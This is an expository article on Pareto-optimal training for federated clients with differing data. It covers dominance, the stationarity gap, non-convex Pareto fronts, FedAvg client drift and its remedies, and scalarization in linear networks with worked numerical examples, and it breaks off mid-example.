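# Pareto-optimal training when clients' data differ: gradient methods and non-convex Pareto fronts

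## What does Pareto optimality mean when one model serves clients whose data differ?

Pareto-optimal training fits one machine-learning model to several parties when a change that helps one of them can harm another. The parties may be hospitals sharing a diagnostic model, phones sharing a keyboard model, or groups of users of one service. Each party has its own data and so its own loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits those data. The usual practice is to minimise a weighted average of the losses. Pareto-optimal training instead keeps the losses separate and looks for models whose loss for one party cannot be reduced without increasing the loss for another. The idea comes from economics, where it is named after Vilfredo Pareto, and researchers in multi-objective optimisation have worked with it for decades. Its use across separate data holders is recent. *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi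 and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first works to treat each participant's loss as a separate objective.

There are m clients, each with its own data, and they share one model whose parameters form a vector x. Client i has a loss fᵢ(x), usually the model's average error on that client's training examples. Each choice of x therefore produces a list of m numbers, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), and two such lists often have no obvious order.

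### Federated learning and one round of FedAvg

Clients often cannot pool their data, for reasons of privacy, law or sheer volume. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for this case, with phones in mind: the data stay on the clients and only model updates travel to a central server. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats one round many times:

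1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current parameters x.
2. Each of these clients starts from x and takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data.
3. Each sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the x of the next round.

Client i's weight in the average is normally pᵢ = nᵢ/n, its share of all the training examples. The common starting point in step 2 matters. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but a model better than either when they had started from the same ones.

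Suppose every client takes part and takes a single gradient step of size η on all its data. The server then computes Σ pᵢ(x − η∇fᵢ(x)), which equals x − η Σ pᵢ∇fᵢ(x). This is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum Σ pᵢfᵢ(x). With more local steps the equivalence is no longer exact, but Hu and colleagues argue that for small step sizes FedAvg still minimises an approximation of that sum. The weights pᵢ, which determine how much each client's loss counts, must therefore be chosen before training starts, and by default they are usually based on dataset size. Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026) write in *FedPCD* that when client data differ, the averaged update can bring large gains for some clients and little or no gain, or a loss, for others.

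### How client data differ

Data are i.i.d. when all examples are independent draws from one distribution. Client data rarely are, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the standard list of departures. The inputs can differ, as when people write the same words with different slant and stroke width. The mix of labels can differ, as with kangaroos, which are found in Australia and in zoos. Examples with the same label can look different from place to place, as when parked cars are covered in snow in winter in only some regions. The same input can also carry different labels, because people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence or would type different next words. Some clients also hold far more data than others. Real datasets probably mix all of these, while most artificial test sets at the time varied only the mix of labels.

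One model can be the best for all clients, however much their inputs or numbers of examples differ, if each input has the same label probabilities at every client and the model is flexible enough. A model too small to fit everything still has to trade one client's errors against another's. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) gives an example of the opposite extreme, in which two clients hold the same image of a digit and one labels it 7, the other 1. If the model gives probability p to 7 and 1 − p to 1, the first client's loss is −log p and the second's is −log(1 − p), so no change in p lowers both. Clients that differ only in how common each label is fall between these extremes. By Bayes' rule, this difference changes the correct label probabilities for an ambiguous input but not for an input that fits only one label.

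Hospitals show most of these differences at once. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, trained models to predict death and illness among 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. Haiti had 13,456 patients and the smaller of two Honduran sites had 283, so weighting sites by size gives Haiti nearly fifty times the weight of that site. Women made up 59.1% of patients in Haiti and 8.2% in Mexico. Within a year, 4.7% of patients in Haiti had died, compared with 2.2% in Mexico. Data collection and access to treatment also differed, so the same medical record could plausibly mean different things at different sites.

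Federated training beat single-site training overall. Mexico and the Honduran sites gained clearly, but Haiti gained almost nothing. Jackson and colleagues attribute Haiti's result partly to its size and partly to its distinct epidemic, and they suspect that the other sites' data may even make the model worse for Haiti.

Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, came closer to observing a trade-off. They ran FedAvg on brain scans at three sites with 149, 325 and 38 cases. More training rounds improved the shared model at some sites and worsened it at others, so the team chose 50 rounds as a balance. At the first site, the shared model reached a Dice score of 0.80 (the score measures overlap with the expert's outline, from 0 to 1), compared with 0.88 for a model trained on that site's data alone. These results suggest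 a trade-off but don't prove one, because the decline at some sites could also come from overfitting, as Hindawi and colleagues note.

Both studies measured performance on patients the model had not seen, whereas the losses fᵢ are usually training losses. A shared model cannot fit a client's training data better than the best model of the same design fitted to those data alone. But it can do better on a small site's new patients, because it has also been trained on other sites' cases. A client can therefore benefit from joining a federation even if its loss conflicts with everyone else's.

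### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another when it is at least as good for every client and strictly better for at least one. In symbols, x dominates y if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for all i and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for some j. A model is Pareto optimal if no model dominates it. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no model is strictly better for every client at once, which is easier to satisfy. Suppose that two clients have only four models to choose from:

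| Model | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | Pareto optimal |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | Pareto optimal |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | only weakly Pareto optimal |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | neither |

B dominates C because client 2 does better with B and client 1 does equally well with either. C is still weakly optimal, since no model in the table is better than C for both clients. D is not even weakly optimal, because B is better for both. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because client 1 does better with A and client 2 does better with B.

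The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the Pareto set from the Pareto front. The set contains the Pareto-optimal models, here A and B, and the front contains their loss values, here the points (0.10, 0.40) and (0.20, 0.20). With continuous parameters, the front is typically a curve for two clients and a surface for three. Its shape matters because, for some shapes, there are Pareto-optimal models that do not minimise any weighted sum of the clients' losses.

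Pareto optimality does not guarantee that a model is fair to every client. It excludes only models that could be improved for one client without making another worse off. Model A is Pareto optimal although client 2's loss is four times client 1's, and so is any model that is the unique best for one client and useless to the rest. Hu and colleagues write that Pareto optimality immediately enforces fairness, since it forbids improving one user by sacrificing others. That is true of a training method that starts from some model and never makes any client worse off, but not of Pareto-optimal models in general. Choosing among Pareto-optimal models requires further information about which trade-off is wanted, which the literature often expresses as a preference vector.

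### Conflicting gradients and the stationarity gap

Training adjusts millions of parameters, mainly using the gradient ∇fᵢ(x), the direction in which client i's loss rises fastest. A small step v changes that loss by about ∇fᵢ(x)·v. A common descent direction is a v for which this product is negative for every client. Two clients' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. In that case, a small step against one client's gradient raises the other client's loss.

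Clients whose losses conflict can still both improve, as a toy model with two parameters shows. Client 1's loss is half the squared distance from the parameter vector x to (−1, 0), and client 2's is half the squared distance from x to (1, 0).

- At x = (0, 2) the gradients are (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Their inner product is 3, so there is no conflict.
- At x = (0, ½) they are (1, ½) and (−1, ½), with inner product −¾. They conflict, yet a step straight down, along (0, −1), lowers both losses.
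- At x = (0, 0) they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), exactly opposed. Whatever lowers one loss raises the other.

At the middle model, using a weighted average of the gradients can harm a client unnecessarily. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged gradient is (0.8, 0.5), and its inner product with client 2's gradient is −0.55. A small step opposite the averaged gradient therefore raises client 2's loss, even though a different step would lower both clients' losses.

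Shared progress ends, to first order, when no common descent direction remains. A model in that position is Pareto stationary. The stationarity gap measures how far a model is from it:

G(x) = min ‖λ₁∇f₁(x) + … + λₘ∇fₘ(x)‖, over all weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1.

The weighted sums inside the bars are the convex combinations of the gradients, and G(x) is the length of the shortest one. In the toy case, G(x) equals the distance from x to the line segment between the two clients' optima, so its values for the three models are 2, ½ and 0.

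The gap G(x) is defined using weights, but it is zero exactly when there is no common descent direction at x, which is the definition of stationarity. Sampaio (2026), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, derives this equivalence from Gordan's theorem, a classical result on linear inequalities. A direct proof takes two steps.

Suppose first that some convex combination Σ λᵢ∇fᵢ(x) is zero. Then Σ λᵢ(∇fᵢ(x)·v) is zero for every direction v. If v lowered every loss to first order, each ∇fᵢ(x)·v would be negative. At least one weight is positive, so the sum would be negative too. Therefore no such v exists.

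Now suppose that no convex combination is zero, and let g be the shortest. The straight line from g to any client's gradient consists of convex combinations too, so moving a little way along it cannot make g shorter. The squared length ‖g + t(∇fᵢ(x) − g)‖² has slope 2g·(∇fᵢ(x) − g) at t = 0, and this slope must be at least zero. Hence g·∇fᵢ(x) ≥ ‖g‖² > 0 for every client, and −g is a common descent direction. (It is the direction that MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, follows.)

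The last inequality also means that a small step along −g lowers every client's loss at a rate of at least G(x)². Multiplying one client's loss by a constant leaves the stationary models unchanged but changes the gap everywhere else, so gaps computed from differently scaled losses are not comparable. G(x) is also never larger than the smallest individual gradient norm, so it is zero whenever one client's gradient is zero, however much the other clients could still gain.

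### What stationarity says about optimality

A Pareto-optimal model is weakly Pareto optimal by definition. If the losses are smooth, a weakly Pareto-optimal model is also Pareto stationary, because a common descent direction would lead to a nearby model that is better for every client.

A stationary model is also weakly Pareto optimal if the losses are convex. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum. If all the losses are convex and Σ λᵢ∇fᵢ(x) = 0, then x minimises the weighted sum Σ λᵢfᵢ. A model that was strictly better for every client would make that sum smaller, so no such model exists, and x is weakly Pareto optimal. Sampaio formally states that, for convex losses, a model is stationary if and only if it is weakly Pareto optimal.

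A stationary model can still fall short of full Pareto optimality when a client's weight is zero. Let client 1's loss be flat at its minimum for every x between −1 and 1, and let client 2's be (x − 1)². At x = 0 client 1's gradient is zero, so putting all the weight on client 1 makes the model stationary. But x = 1 is just as good for client 1 and better for client 2. This cannot happen if every weight is positive, because a dominating model would lower the weighted sum. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning* that it also cannot happen with strongly convex losses, which have no flat stretches.

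When losses are non-convex, as they are for neural networks, a stationary model may not be even weakly optimal. For example, two clients might have identical data and a loss with two valleys, one deeper than the other. The gradient and the gap are both zero at the bottom of the shallower valley, but the bottom of the deeper one is better for both clients. The earlier problem also recurs in flat regions, where training can count as finished because one client's gradient is zero, even though others could still improve without making that client worse off.

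Researchers still settle for stationarity because finding a Pareto-optimal model is NP-hard in general, as Yang and colleagues point out, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Training a neural network on a single loss involves the same compromise, since gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to reach a global minimum.

### Clients as objectives, or tasks as objectives

Papers use "federated" and "multi-objective" together for two different problems. In the first, each client's loss is an objective, as in the work of Hu and colleagues. In the second, the objectives are tasks that all clients share, and each task's loss is averaged over clients. If the six HIV sites were predicting two outcomes, such as death and tuberculosis, the first problem could have six objectives, one per site. The second would have two, one per outcome, regardless of how many sites joined.

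Yang and colleagues represent both cases with a grid that has a row for each task and a column for each client. A table of zeros and ones marks which client has which task, and each row's marked entries are averaged into one objective. Each client becomes an objective if every client has a task of its own, while the shared-task problem results if they all have every task. Clients can also have different subsets of the tasks, as when customer groups on a shopping site care about different combinations of price, brand and delivery speed.

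Readers cannot reliably tell from a problem's name whether its objectives are clients or tasks. Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning*, proposed using "multi-objective federated learning" when clients are treated as objectives and reserving "federated multi-objective learning" for clients that jointly solve a problem with several objectives. However, *FedCARE* (2026), on healthcare, used the first name for a problem whose objectives are losses averaged over participating clients. *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) also treats tasks as objectives and weights all clients equally. Some problems involve conflict both between clients and within a single client. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026), on adapting language models to their users,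 distinguishes conflict between clients with different preferences from conflict among one client's objectives.

The difference determines how much a guarantee means for an individual client. If the shared-task problem has only one task, its only objective is the average loss over clients. A Pareto-optimal model is then one that minimises this average, which is also FedAvg's goal, and the weights in this average fix the trade-off between Haiti and Honduras. With two tasks, the method balances death against tuberculosis. Even if its steps provably lower both average losses, they may not lower the loss of a particular hospital.

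## Why can federated averaging miss good compromise models?

FedAvg can miss a good compromise for two reasons. First, it aims to minimise a weighted sum of the client losses, and some Pareto-optimal models do not minimise any weighted sum. Second, when clients take more than one local step per round, FedAvg generally does not reach that minimum, and it can settle on a model when another has lower loss for every client. This second problem, called client drift, occurs even when every loss is convex. Several known remedies address client drift, but they do not solve the first problem.

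### How a weighted sum selects a model

Each model can be plotted as a point, with client 1's loss f₁ on the horizontal axis and client 2's loss f₂ on the vertical axis. If client 1 has weight λ and client 2 has weight 1 − λ, all points with the same weighted sum c lie on the line λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂ = c. The weights set the line's slope, and lowering c slides the line towards the lower left. Minimising the sum means lowering c as far as possible while the line still touches an attainable point. That point is the minimiser, and every other attainable point lies on the line or above it. A line in this position is called a supporting line, or a supporting hyperplane when there are more than two clients. A weighted sum can select a model only if a supporting line passes through that model's point.

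Models A and B from the earlier table have losses (0.10, 0.40) and (0.20, 0.20). Another model, E, has losses (0.14, 0.34). E is Pareto optimal, since A is worse for client 2 and B is worse for client 1. But A has the smallest weighted sum whenever λ is above 2/3, and B does whenever λ is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, A and B tie at 0.200 while E scores 0.207. E never has the smallest weighted sum because it lies above the straight line from A to B.

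De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state the two theorems that explain this, for use in designing load-bearing structures. The first, which came up in the discussion of stationarity, is that a model that minimises a weighted sum is Pareto optimal if every weight is positive, and otherwise at least weakly Pareto optimal.

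The converse holds under a convexity condition. Adding the non-negative orthant to the set of attainable loss vectors gives an enlarged set, which contains every vector at least as large in each coordinate as some attainable one. If this enlarged set is convex, every weakly Pareto-optimal model minimises some weighted sum of the losses with non-negative weights. This is because, when a model is weakly optimal, the enlarged set contains no point strictly below the model's losses in every coordinate. The region strictly below is also convex, so a hyperplane separates it from the enlarged set, and the hyperplane's coefficients serve as the weights. None of them can be negative, because the enlarged set extends upwards without limit in every coordinate.

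De Weer and colleagues call a front convex when the front plus the orthant is a convex set. Adding the orthant matters because the attainable losses of a model with one parameter form only a curve, which is rarely a convex set. The addition fills in everything above and to the right of the curve and leaves the front unchanged.

Even when the front is convex, adjusting the weights cannot single out every compromise. If part of the front is straight, one choice of weights gives every point on that part the same weighted average loss, and any other choice selects one of its endpoints or a point beyond them.

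The same separation argument shows that, for each model that weighted sums miss, some random mixture of other models has a lower expected loss for every client. Using A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives expected losses of (0.14, 0.32), which is as good as E for client 1 and better for client 2. A slightly different mixture is better than E for both. Someone who can randomise therefore has little reason to want E, but a hospital that needs the same patient record to produce the same risk score every day cannot randomise.

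### Non-convex losses do not imply a non-convex front

If the parameters range over a convex set and every loss is convex, the front is convex. Suppose we mix the parameters of two models x and y in proportions t and 1 − t. Because the losses are convex, each client's loss at the mixed model is at most the same mixture of its losses at x and y. The mixture of the two loss vectors therefore lies in the enlarged set, as convexity requires.

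Non-convex losses do not always produce a non-convex Pareto front. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and two clients have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The Pareto-optimal models are those from w = −1 to w = 1. If the losses have weights λ and 1 − λ, their weighted sum has its minimum at w = 2λ − 1, so varying λ from 0 to 1 reaches all of these models. If we instead write w = v³ and train v, client 1's loss becomes (v³ − 1)², which is not convex because it curves downwards for v between 0 and about 0.74. But v³ still takes every real value, so the same pairs of losses are attainable and the front is unchanged.

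Convexity of the front is thus a property of the attainable losses, whereas convexity of a loss depends on how the model is parametrised. Neural networks have non-convex losses, but their fronts may still be convex. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, correctly say that non-i.i.d. client data can cause a non-convex front. They conclude that methods like FedAvg cannot achieve a Pareto-optimal solution of their problem. Taken literally, this is too strong, because minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives some Pareto-optimal model, although it may be unable to give the one that somebody wants.

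### A front that weighted sums almost entirely miss

A small change to the last example makes nearly the whole front unreachable. Keep the single parameter w and let the losses be

f₁(w) = 1 − exp(−(w − 1)²) and f₂(w) = 1 − exp(−(w + 1)²).

Each client still prefers models closer to its own optimum, at 1 or −1, so the Pareto-optimal models are again those from −1 to 1. The difference is that each loss now levels off near 1. A client that is already far from its optimum loses little if the model moves further away. Some models on client 1's side of the front are:

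| w | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 0.707 | 0.082 | 0.946 | 0.514 |
| 0.9575 | 0.002 | 0.978 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.491 |

The even compromise, w = 0, gives each client a loss of 0.632, so its weighted sum is 0.632 for any weights λ and 1 − λ. The weighted sum is 0.982(1 − λ) at w = 1 and 0.982λ at w = −1. Either λ or 1 − λ is at most one half, so one of these two extreme models always has a weighted sum of 0.491 or less, and no choice of weights makes w = 0 the minimizer.

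Calculus shows how much else is out of reach. The derivative of the weighted sum is zero when

λ/(1 − λ) = e^(−4w) · (1 + w)/(1 − w).

For any w strictly between −1 and 1, this equation gives a valid λ, so every model in that range is a stationary point of some weighted sum. Substituting that λ into the second derivative gives a positive multiple of 2w² − 1. The stationary point is therefore a local minimum if |w| is above 1/√2, about 0.707, and a local maximum if |w| is below it.

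A local minimum need not be the global minimum. With equal weights, the sum has two global minima, at the non-zero solutions of w = tanh(2w), which are about ±0.9575. As λ rises from ½ to 1, the global minimum moves from 0.9575 to 1, and as λ falls from ½ to 0, it moves from −0.9575 to −1. The global minimisers of weighted sums therefore all have |w| of at least 0.9575. The most balanced losses among them are 0.002 for one client and 0.978 for the other.

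Gradient descent does little to widen the choice of models. If it starts at w = 0.01 with equal weights, where both clients have losses close to 0.63, it moves to w = 0.9575, which nearly eliminates client 1's loss and raises client 2's almost to its maximum. With other weights, descent can stop between 0.707 and 0.9575, but only at the worse of two local minima of the weighted sum. For example, w = 0.8 is a local minimum when client 1 has weight 0.27 and client 2 has 0.73. Client 2's loss there is 0.96 despite its larger weight, and the weighted sum is 0.71, compared with 0.26 for a model near w = −1.

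Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, ran a version of this example with several parameters, again with the two optima 2 apart. They minimised weighted sums 100 times with random weights, and all the solutions lay at the extremes of the front.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the weighted sum is for. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, describe FedAvg's objective as utilitarian because it minimizes average loss regardless of how that loss is distributed among clients. On a utilitarian view, w = 0.9575 is better than w = 0 because its average loss is 0.490 instead of 0.632.

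There are two difficulties with this reply. The verdict depends on how the losses are scaled: with squared distances, equal weights choose w = 0, although each client ranks the models exactly as before. The weights are also a poor control for anyone who wants to adjust the balance between clients. Raising λ from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the best model jump from about −0.96 to about 0.96, with nothing in between. (Other objectives, such as the larger of the two losses, do select w = 0.)

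### Client drift

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2024), in *AdaFed*, call the weighted sum the core principle behind FedAvg and infer that FedAvg can converge only to points on the convex envelope of the front. This follows if each client takes one full gradient step per round, but clients usually take many steps to save communication, and the extra steps shift the result.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) explain in *SCAFFOLD* that, during a round, each client moves from the shared model towards the optimum of its own loss. Averaging the clients' models therefore pulls the shared model towards the average of the client optima, which is generally not the optimum of the average loss. This happens even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data for each gradient, so client sampling and gradient noise are not the cause.

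An example with two parameters, x and y, shows how large the error can be:

- Client 1's loss is ½(x² + 10y²). Its optimum is (0, 0), and its loss is ten times as sensitive to y as to x.
- Client 2's loss is ½(10(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²). Its optimum is (1, 1), and its loss is ten times as sensitive to x as to y.

A good compromise gives each client roughly what it needs in the parameter that matters more to it. With equal weights, the average loss is lowest at x = 10/11 and y = 1/11, where each client's loss is 0.455. FedAvg with step size 0.05 converges to a different model for each number of local steps:

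| Local steps per round | Limit (x, y) | Loss of each client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.909, 0.091) | 0.455 |
| 2 | (0.885, 0.115) | 0.458 |
| 5 | (0.811, 0.189) | 0.508 |
| 10 | (0.713, 0.287) | 0.665 |
| 20 | (0.609, 0.391) | 0.949 |
| until each client reaches its optimum | (0.500, 0.500) | 1.375 |

With 20 local steps, both clients' losses are about twice what they are with one. The resulting model is not even weakly Pareto optimal, because the model in the first row is better for both clients. The losses and the front are convex, so the difficulty weighted sums have with non-convex fronts does not explain this result.

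Some of this inaccuracy is a trade-off for speed. At this step size, each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 0.725 with one local step and by 0.179 with 20. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, argue that drift should be seen as faster convergence to a less accurate point. Karimireddy and colleagues describe drift as slowing FedAvg down. The two accounts are compatible because they measure different things. FedAvg quickly approaches the wrong model with a fixed step size, and it needs much smaller steps, and therefore more rounds, to get close to the right one.

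### What FedAvg minimises instead

Charles and Konečný show that, for quadratic losses, a round of FedAvg is equivalent to one gradient step on a surrogate loss. The surrogate keeps each client's optimum but changes its curvatures. With step size η and K local steps, a curvature h becomes (1 − (1 − ηh)^K)/η.

In the example, 20 steps of size 0.05 turn the curvatures 1 and 10 into 12.8 and 20. Only their ratio affects where the minimum lies, and it has shrunk from 10 to about 1.6. The clients' updates still carry good information about where each optimum is, but much less about how fast each loss rises away from it, which the server would need to find the compromise at (0.909, 0.091).

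Hu and colleagues give a more general interpretation, based on the proximal map. For a loss f and a number η > 0, this map sends a model w to the model x that minimises f(x) + ‖x − w‖²/(2η). A small η keeps x close to w, much like a single short gradient step, while a large η lets x move nearly to the minimum of f. The proximal average of several convex losses is the function whose proximal map equals the weighted average of the clients' proximal maps.

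The two extremes of this function match the two extremes of FedAvg. As η approaches zero, the proximal average becomes the ordinary weighted sum Σ λᵢfᵢ(w), which FedAvg minimises with one local step. As η grows without limit, it becomes the smallest value of Σ λᵢfᵢ(wᵢ) over all client models wᵢ whose weighted average is w. The average of the clients' own optima minimises that function, and FedAvg reaches this average if clients train to convergence in every round. Hu and colleagues therefore interpret FedAvg with an intermediate number of local steps as minimising a proximal average with an intermediate η, although this is an analogy and not a theorem.

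It does explain how FedAvg can settle on such a poor model. In the example, the separate models (0, 0) and (1, 1) are each perfect for their own client and average to (0.5, 0.5), so the proximal average with unlimited η is zero at that point. But the clients receive the averaged model, not the separate ones, and it gives each client a loss of 1.375.

### Wrong fixed points and their remedies

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved that the limit of FedAvg, when it has one, satisfies the wrong equation. They removed all randomness by using full gradients and every client. At a minimum of the total loss, the clients' gradients at that model sum to zero. At a limit of FedAvg, what sums to zero is all the gradients that the clients compute during a round, most of them at models that have already drifted. With two local steps of size s the condition is

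Σⱼ [∇fⱼ(x) + ∇fⱼ(x − s∇fⱼ(x))] = 0.

The two-step row of the table satisfies this. For the parameter x, client 1's successive gradients are 0.885 and 0.841, and client 2's are −1.150 and −0.575. All four sum to zero up to rounding, but the first gradients alone, 0.885 and −1.150, do not, so the model does not minimise the total loss.

Pathak and Wainwright also simulated a least-squares problem with 25 clients and 100 parameters. FedAvg reached the optimum with one local step per round, but with 10 or 100 steps its error leveled off above zero.

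Drift does not harm the limit in some special cases. If all clients share an optimum, every gradient is zero there, so local steps do not move the model. Pathak and Wainwright consider this unrealistic and add that such clients would have little reason to train together. Malekmohammadi, Shaloudegi and colleagues disagree on both points in *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021). They argue that large networks can often fit every client's training data perfectly, and that joint training is still useful because it picks out a model that works for everyone. Drift also does no harm to the limit when losses are quadratic with identical curvatures, because the average of the clients' optima then minimizes their average loss. With quadratic losses, drift therefore does lasting harm only if clients differ in both their optima and their curvatures.

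Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out exactly how bad the shift can be for quadratic losses with curvatures between μ and L. The result covers any method that rescales the components of each client's gradient by a common rule based on curvature, as repeated local steps do. Let χ be the largest ratio between the surrogate's curvatures that the rule allows, so that a smaller χ promises faster convergence. The best such rule still has a worst-case shift of

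(L − μχ) / (2μL√χ)

per unit of disagreement, where disagreement is the root-mean-square length of the client gradients at the true optimum. Ordinary local gradient descent with small enough steps attains this value, so no cleverer rule in the class would do better.

With curvatures from 1 to 10, the worst-case shift per unit of client gradient length at the true optimum is zero for a single local step and 0.45 for averaging the client optima. In the two-parameter example, the client gradients at the true optimum have length 1.286 and averaging the client optima gives a shift of 0.579, which is exactly the worst case. With 20 local steps, the example's shift is 0.330 per unit, and the worst case is 0.338.

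A remedy must therefore either shrink the steps or use a method outside this class. Pathak and Wainwright showed that FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the server's model, also has the wrong fixed points. Malekmohammadi and colleagues accept this for a constant step size, but prove that FedProx solves the original problem if the losses are convex, every client takes part, and the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The guarantee applies to a running average of the models.

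Other methods have each client keep information between rounds. In SCAFFOLD, by Karimireddy and colleagues, client i stores an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, and the server stores the average c of these estimates. Each local step then uses ∇fᵢ − cᵢ + c in place of ∇fᵢ. At the best compromise in the example, client 1's gradient is (0.909, 0.909) and client 2's is (−0.909, −0.909). Once the estimates are accurate, each corrected gradient is zero there, so neither client moves away. Keeping cᵢ between rounds is harder for phones that may take part only once than for six hospitals.

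FedSplit, Pathak and Wainwright's own method, also stores a vector zⱼ for each client. The server's model x is the average of these vectors, and client j applies its proximal map to 2x − zⱼ instead of x. At a fixed point, every client's map returns x, so ∇fⱼ(x) = (x − zⱼ)/s. These gradients sum to zero because x is the average of the zⱼ, so x minimises the total loss. The proof assumes convex losses, and Malekmohammadi and colleagues warn that the method may be less stable without strong convexity.

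Correcting for drift does not remove every error. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that random gradients with a constant step size can displace the average model even when all clients have the same loss. Some of that displacement remains no matter how many clients participate.

It is less clear how much drift matters for neural networks. Malekmohammadi and colleagues found that in least-squares and logistic regression, the quality of FedAvg's final model depended almost entirely on the product η(K − 1), with smaller values giving better models. For a convolutional network trained to recognise digits over 200 rounds, the product no longer reliably predicted quality. In their experiments with FedProx on the same kind of network, larger step sizes gave the best results. Over so few rounds, the benefit of faster progress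 may have outweighed the harm of converging to a worse model.

### When drift leads to the missing compromise

Minimizing a weighted sum of the clients' losses cannot reach non-convex parts of a front, but FedAvg sometimes can. Suppose the two clients with the earlier exponential losses, whose optima are 1 and −1, train to convergence in each round. With equal weights, the server averages 1 and −1 and gets w = 0, the even compromise that no weighted sum selects. With weights λ and 1 − λ, it gets 2λ − 1, so varying λ reaches the entire front. The clients don't need to converge fully. With 20 local steps of size 0.05, FedAvg started close to w = 0 moves towards it, whereas with one step it moves away.

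Averaging the optima works in the exponential example because each client's loss depends only on the distance to that client's optimum, so the Pareto-optimal models are exactly those on the straight line between the two optima. In the quadratic example, the Pareto-optimal models lie on a curve that bends away from that line, and averaging the optima gives a model that is bad for both clients. FedAvg does not detect which case applies. Correcting the drift fixes the quadratic example, but in the exponential example it restores descent on the weighted sum of the losses, which moves the model away from w = 0 and back to ±0.9575.

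## When is the Pareto front of a trained model non-convex?

The two-client example with exponential losses has a non-convex front by construction. Whether training produces such fronts depends on how much the model can represent and which parts of it the clients share. The sharpest results are for small linear networks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Yuzheng Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) works out when weighted sums can reach the whole front of such a network. (Yuzheng Hu is not the Hu of FedMGDA+.) Each objective in the paper is the loss on a task rather than a client, and the non-convexity comes from having too few hidden units to serve every task.

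### A linear network with too few hidden units

The network predicts k quantities, one per task, from the same inputs. A shared layer W turns each input into q numbers, where q is the hidden width. Each task i has its own head aᵢ, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers. If the rows of X are the inputs, the predictions for task i are XWaᵢ and its loss is the squared error ‖XWaᵢ − yᵢ‖², where yᵢ contains the task's targets.

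Let ŷᵢ be the vector of the best linear predictions for task i alone over the training examples. Every linear network has an error of at least ‖ŷᵢ − yᵢ‖² on task i, so only the excess above it matters. For a given W, the best head projects ŷᵢ onto the subspace that the q hidden units span. If P is that projection, the excess loss is ‖ŷᵢ‖² − ‖Pŷᵢ‖². The trade-off between tasks therefore depends only on the choice of this q-dimensional subspace.

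When q is at least k, a single q-dimensional subspace can contain all the ŷᵢ. Every excess loss is then zero and the front is one point, which can be reached by minimizing the weighted sum of losses with any positive weights. Hu, Xian and colleagues show that a non-linear network can also fit every task perfectly if it is wide enough. For n training examples and k tasks, nk hidden units are enough in a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. When q is smaller than k and the ŷᵢ are linearly independent, no q-dimensional subspace contains them all, so the network has too few hidden units to bring every excess loss to zero at once.

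### How the attainable region folds

When q = 1, the subspace is a line. Let s be a unit vector along it. For task i, the network recovers (ŷᵢ·s)² out of ‖ŷᵢ‖², so the excess loss is ‖ŷᵢ‖² − (ŷᵢ·s)². The shape of the attainable region follows in three steps.

1. Take the k products ŷᵢ·s with their signs. As s turns through every direction, the list of products traces out the surface of an ellipsoid. Its equation is vᵀG⁻¹v = 1, where G is the table of inner products between the ŷᵢ.
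2. Squaring the products discards their signs. This folds the 2^k sign patterns of the ellipsoid on top of one another. Since s and −s give the same squares, 2^(k−1) surfaces remain.
3. Folded surfaces can cross. Where two of them cross at different slopes on the outer boundary, they leave a valley. A supporting plane at the bottom of the valley would have to be tangent to both surfaces, which is impossible.

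If a Pareto-optimal model sits in such a valley, no weighted sum of the losses selects it. Hu, Xian and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement". These gradients are the slopes of surfaces in the space of losses, so the term does not refer to conflict between clients' training gradients.

### Three tasks by hand

Suppose three tasks have best predictions of length 1, and each pair has inner product −0.2. One such arrangement is

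ŷ₁ = (0.894, 0, 0.447), ŷ₂ = (−0.447, 0.775, 0.447), ŷ₃ = (−0.447, −0.775, 0.447).

Some of the networks with one hidden unit are:

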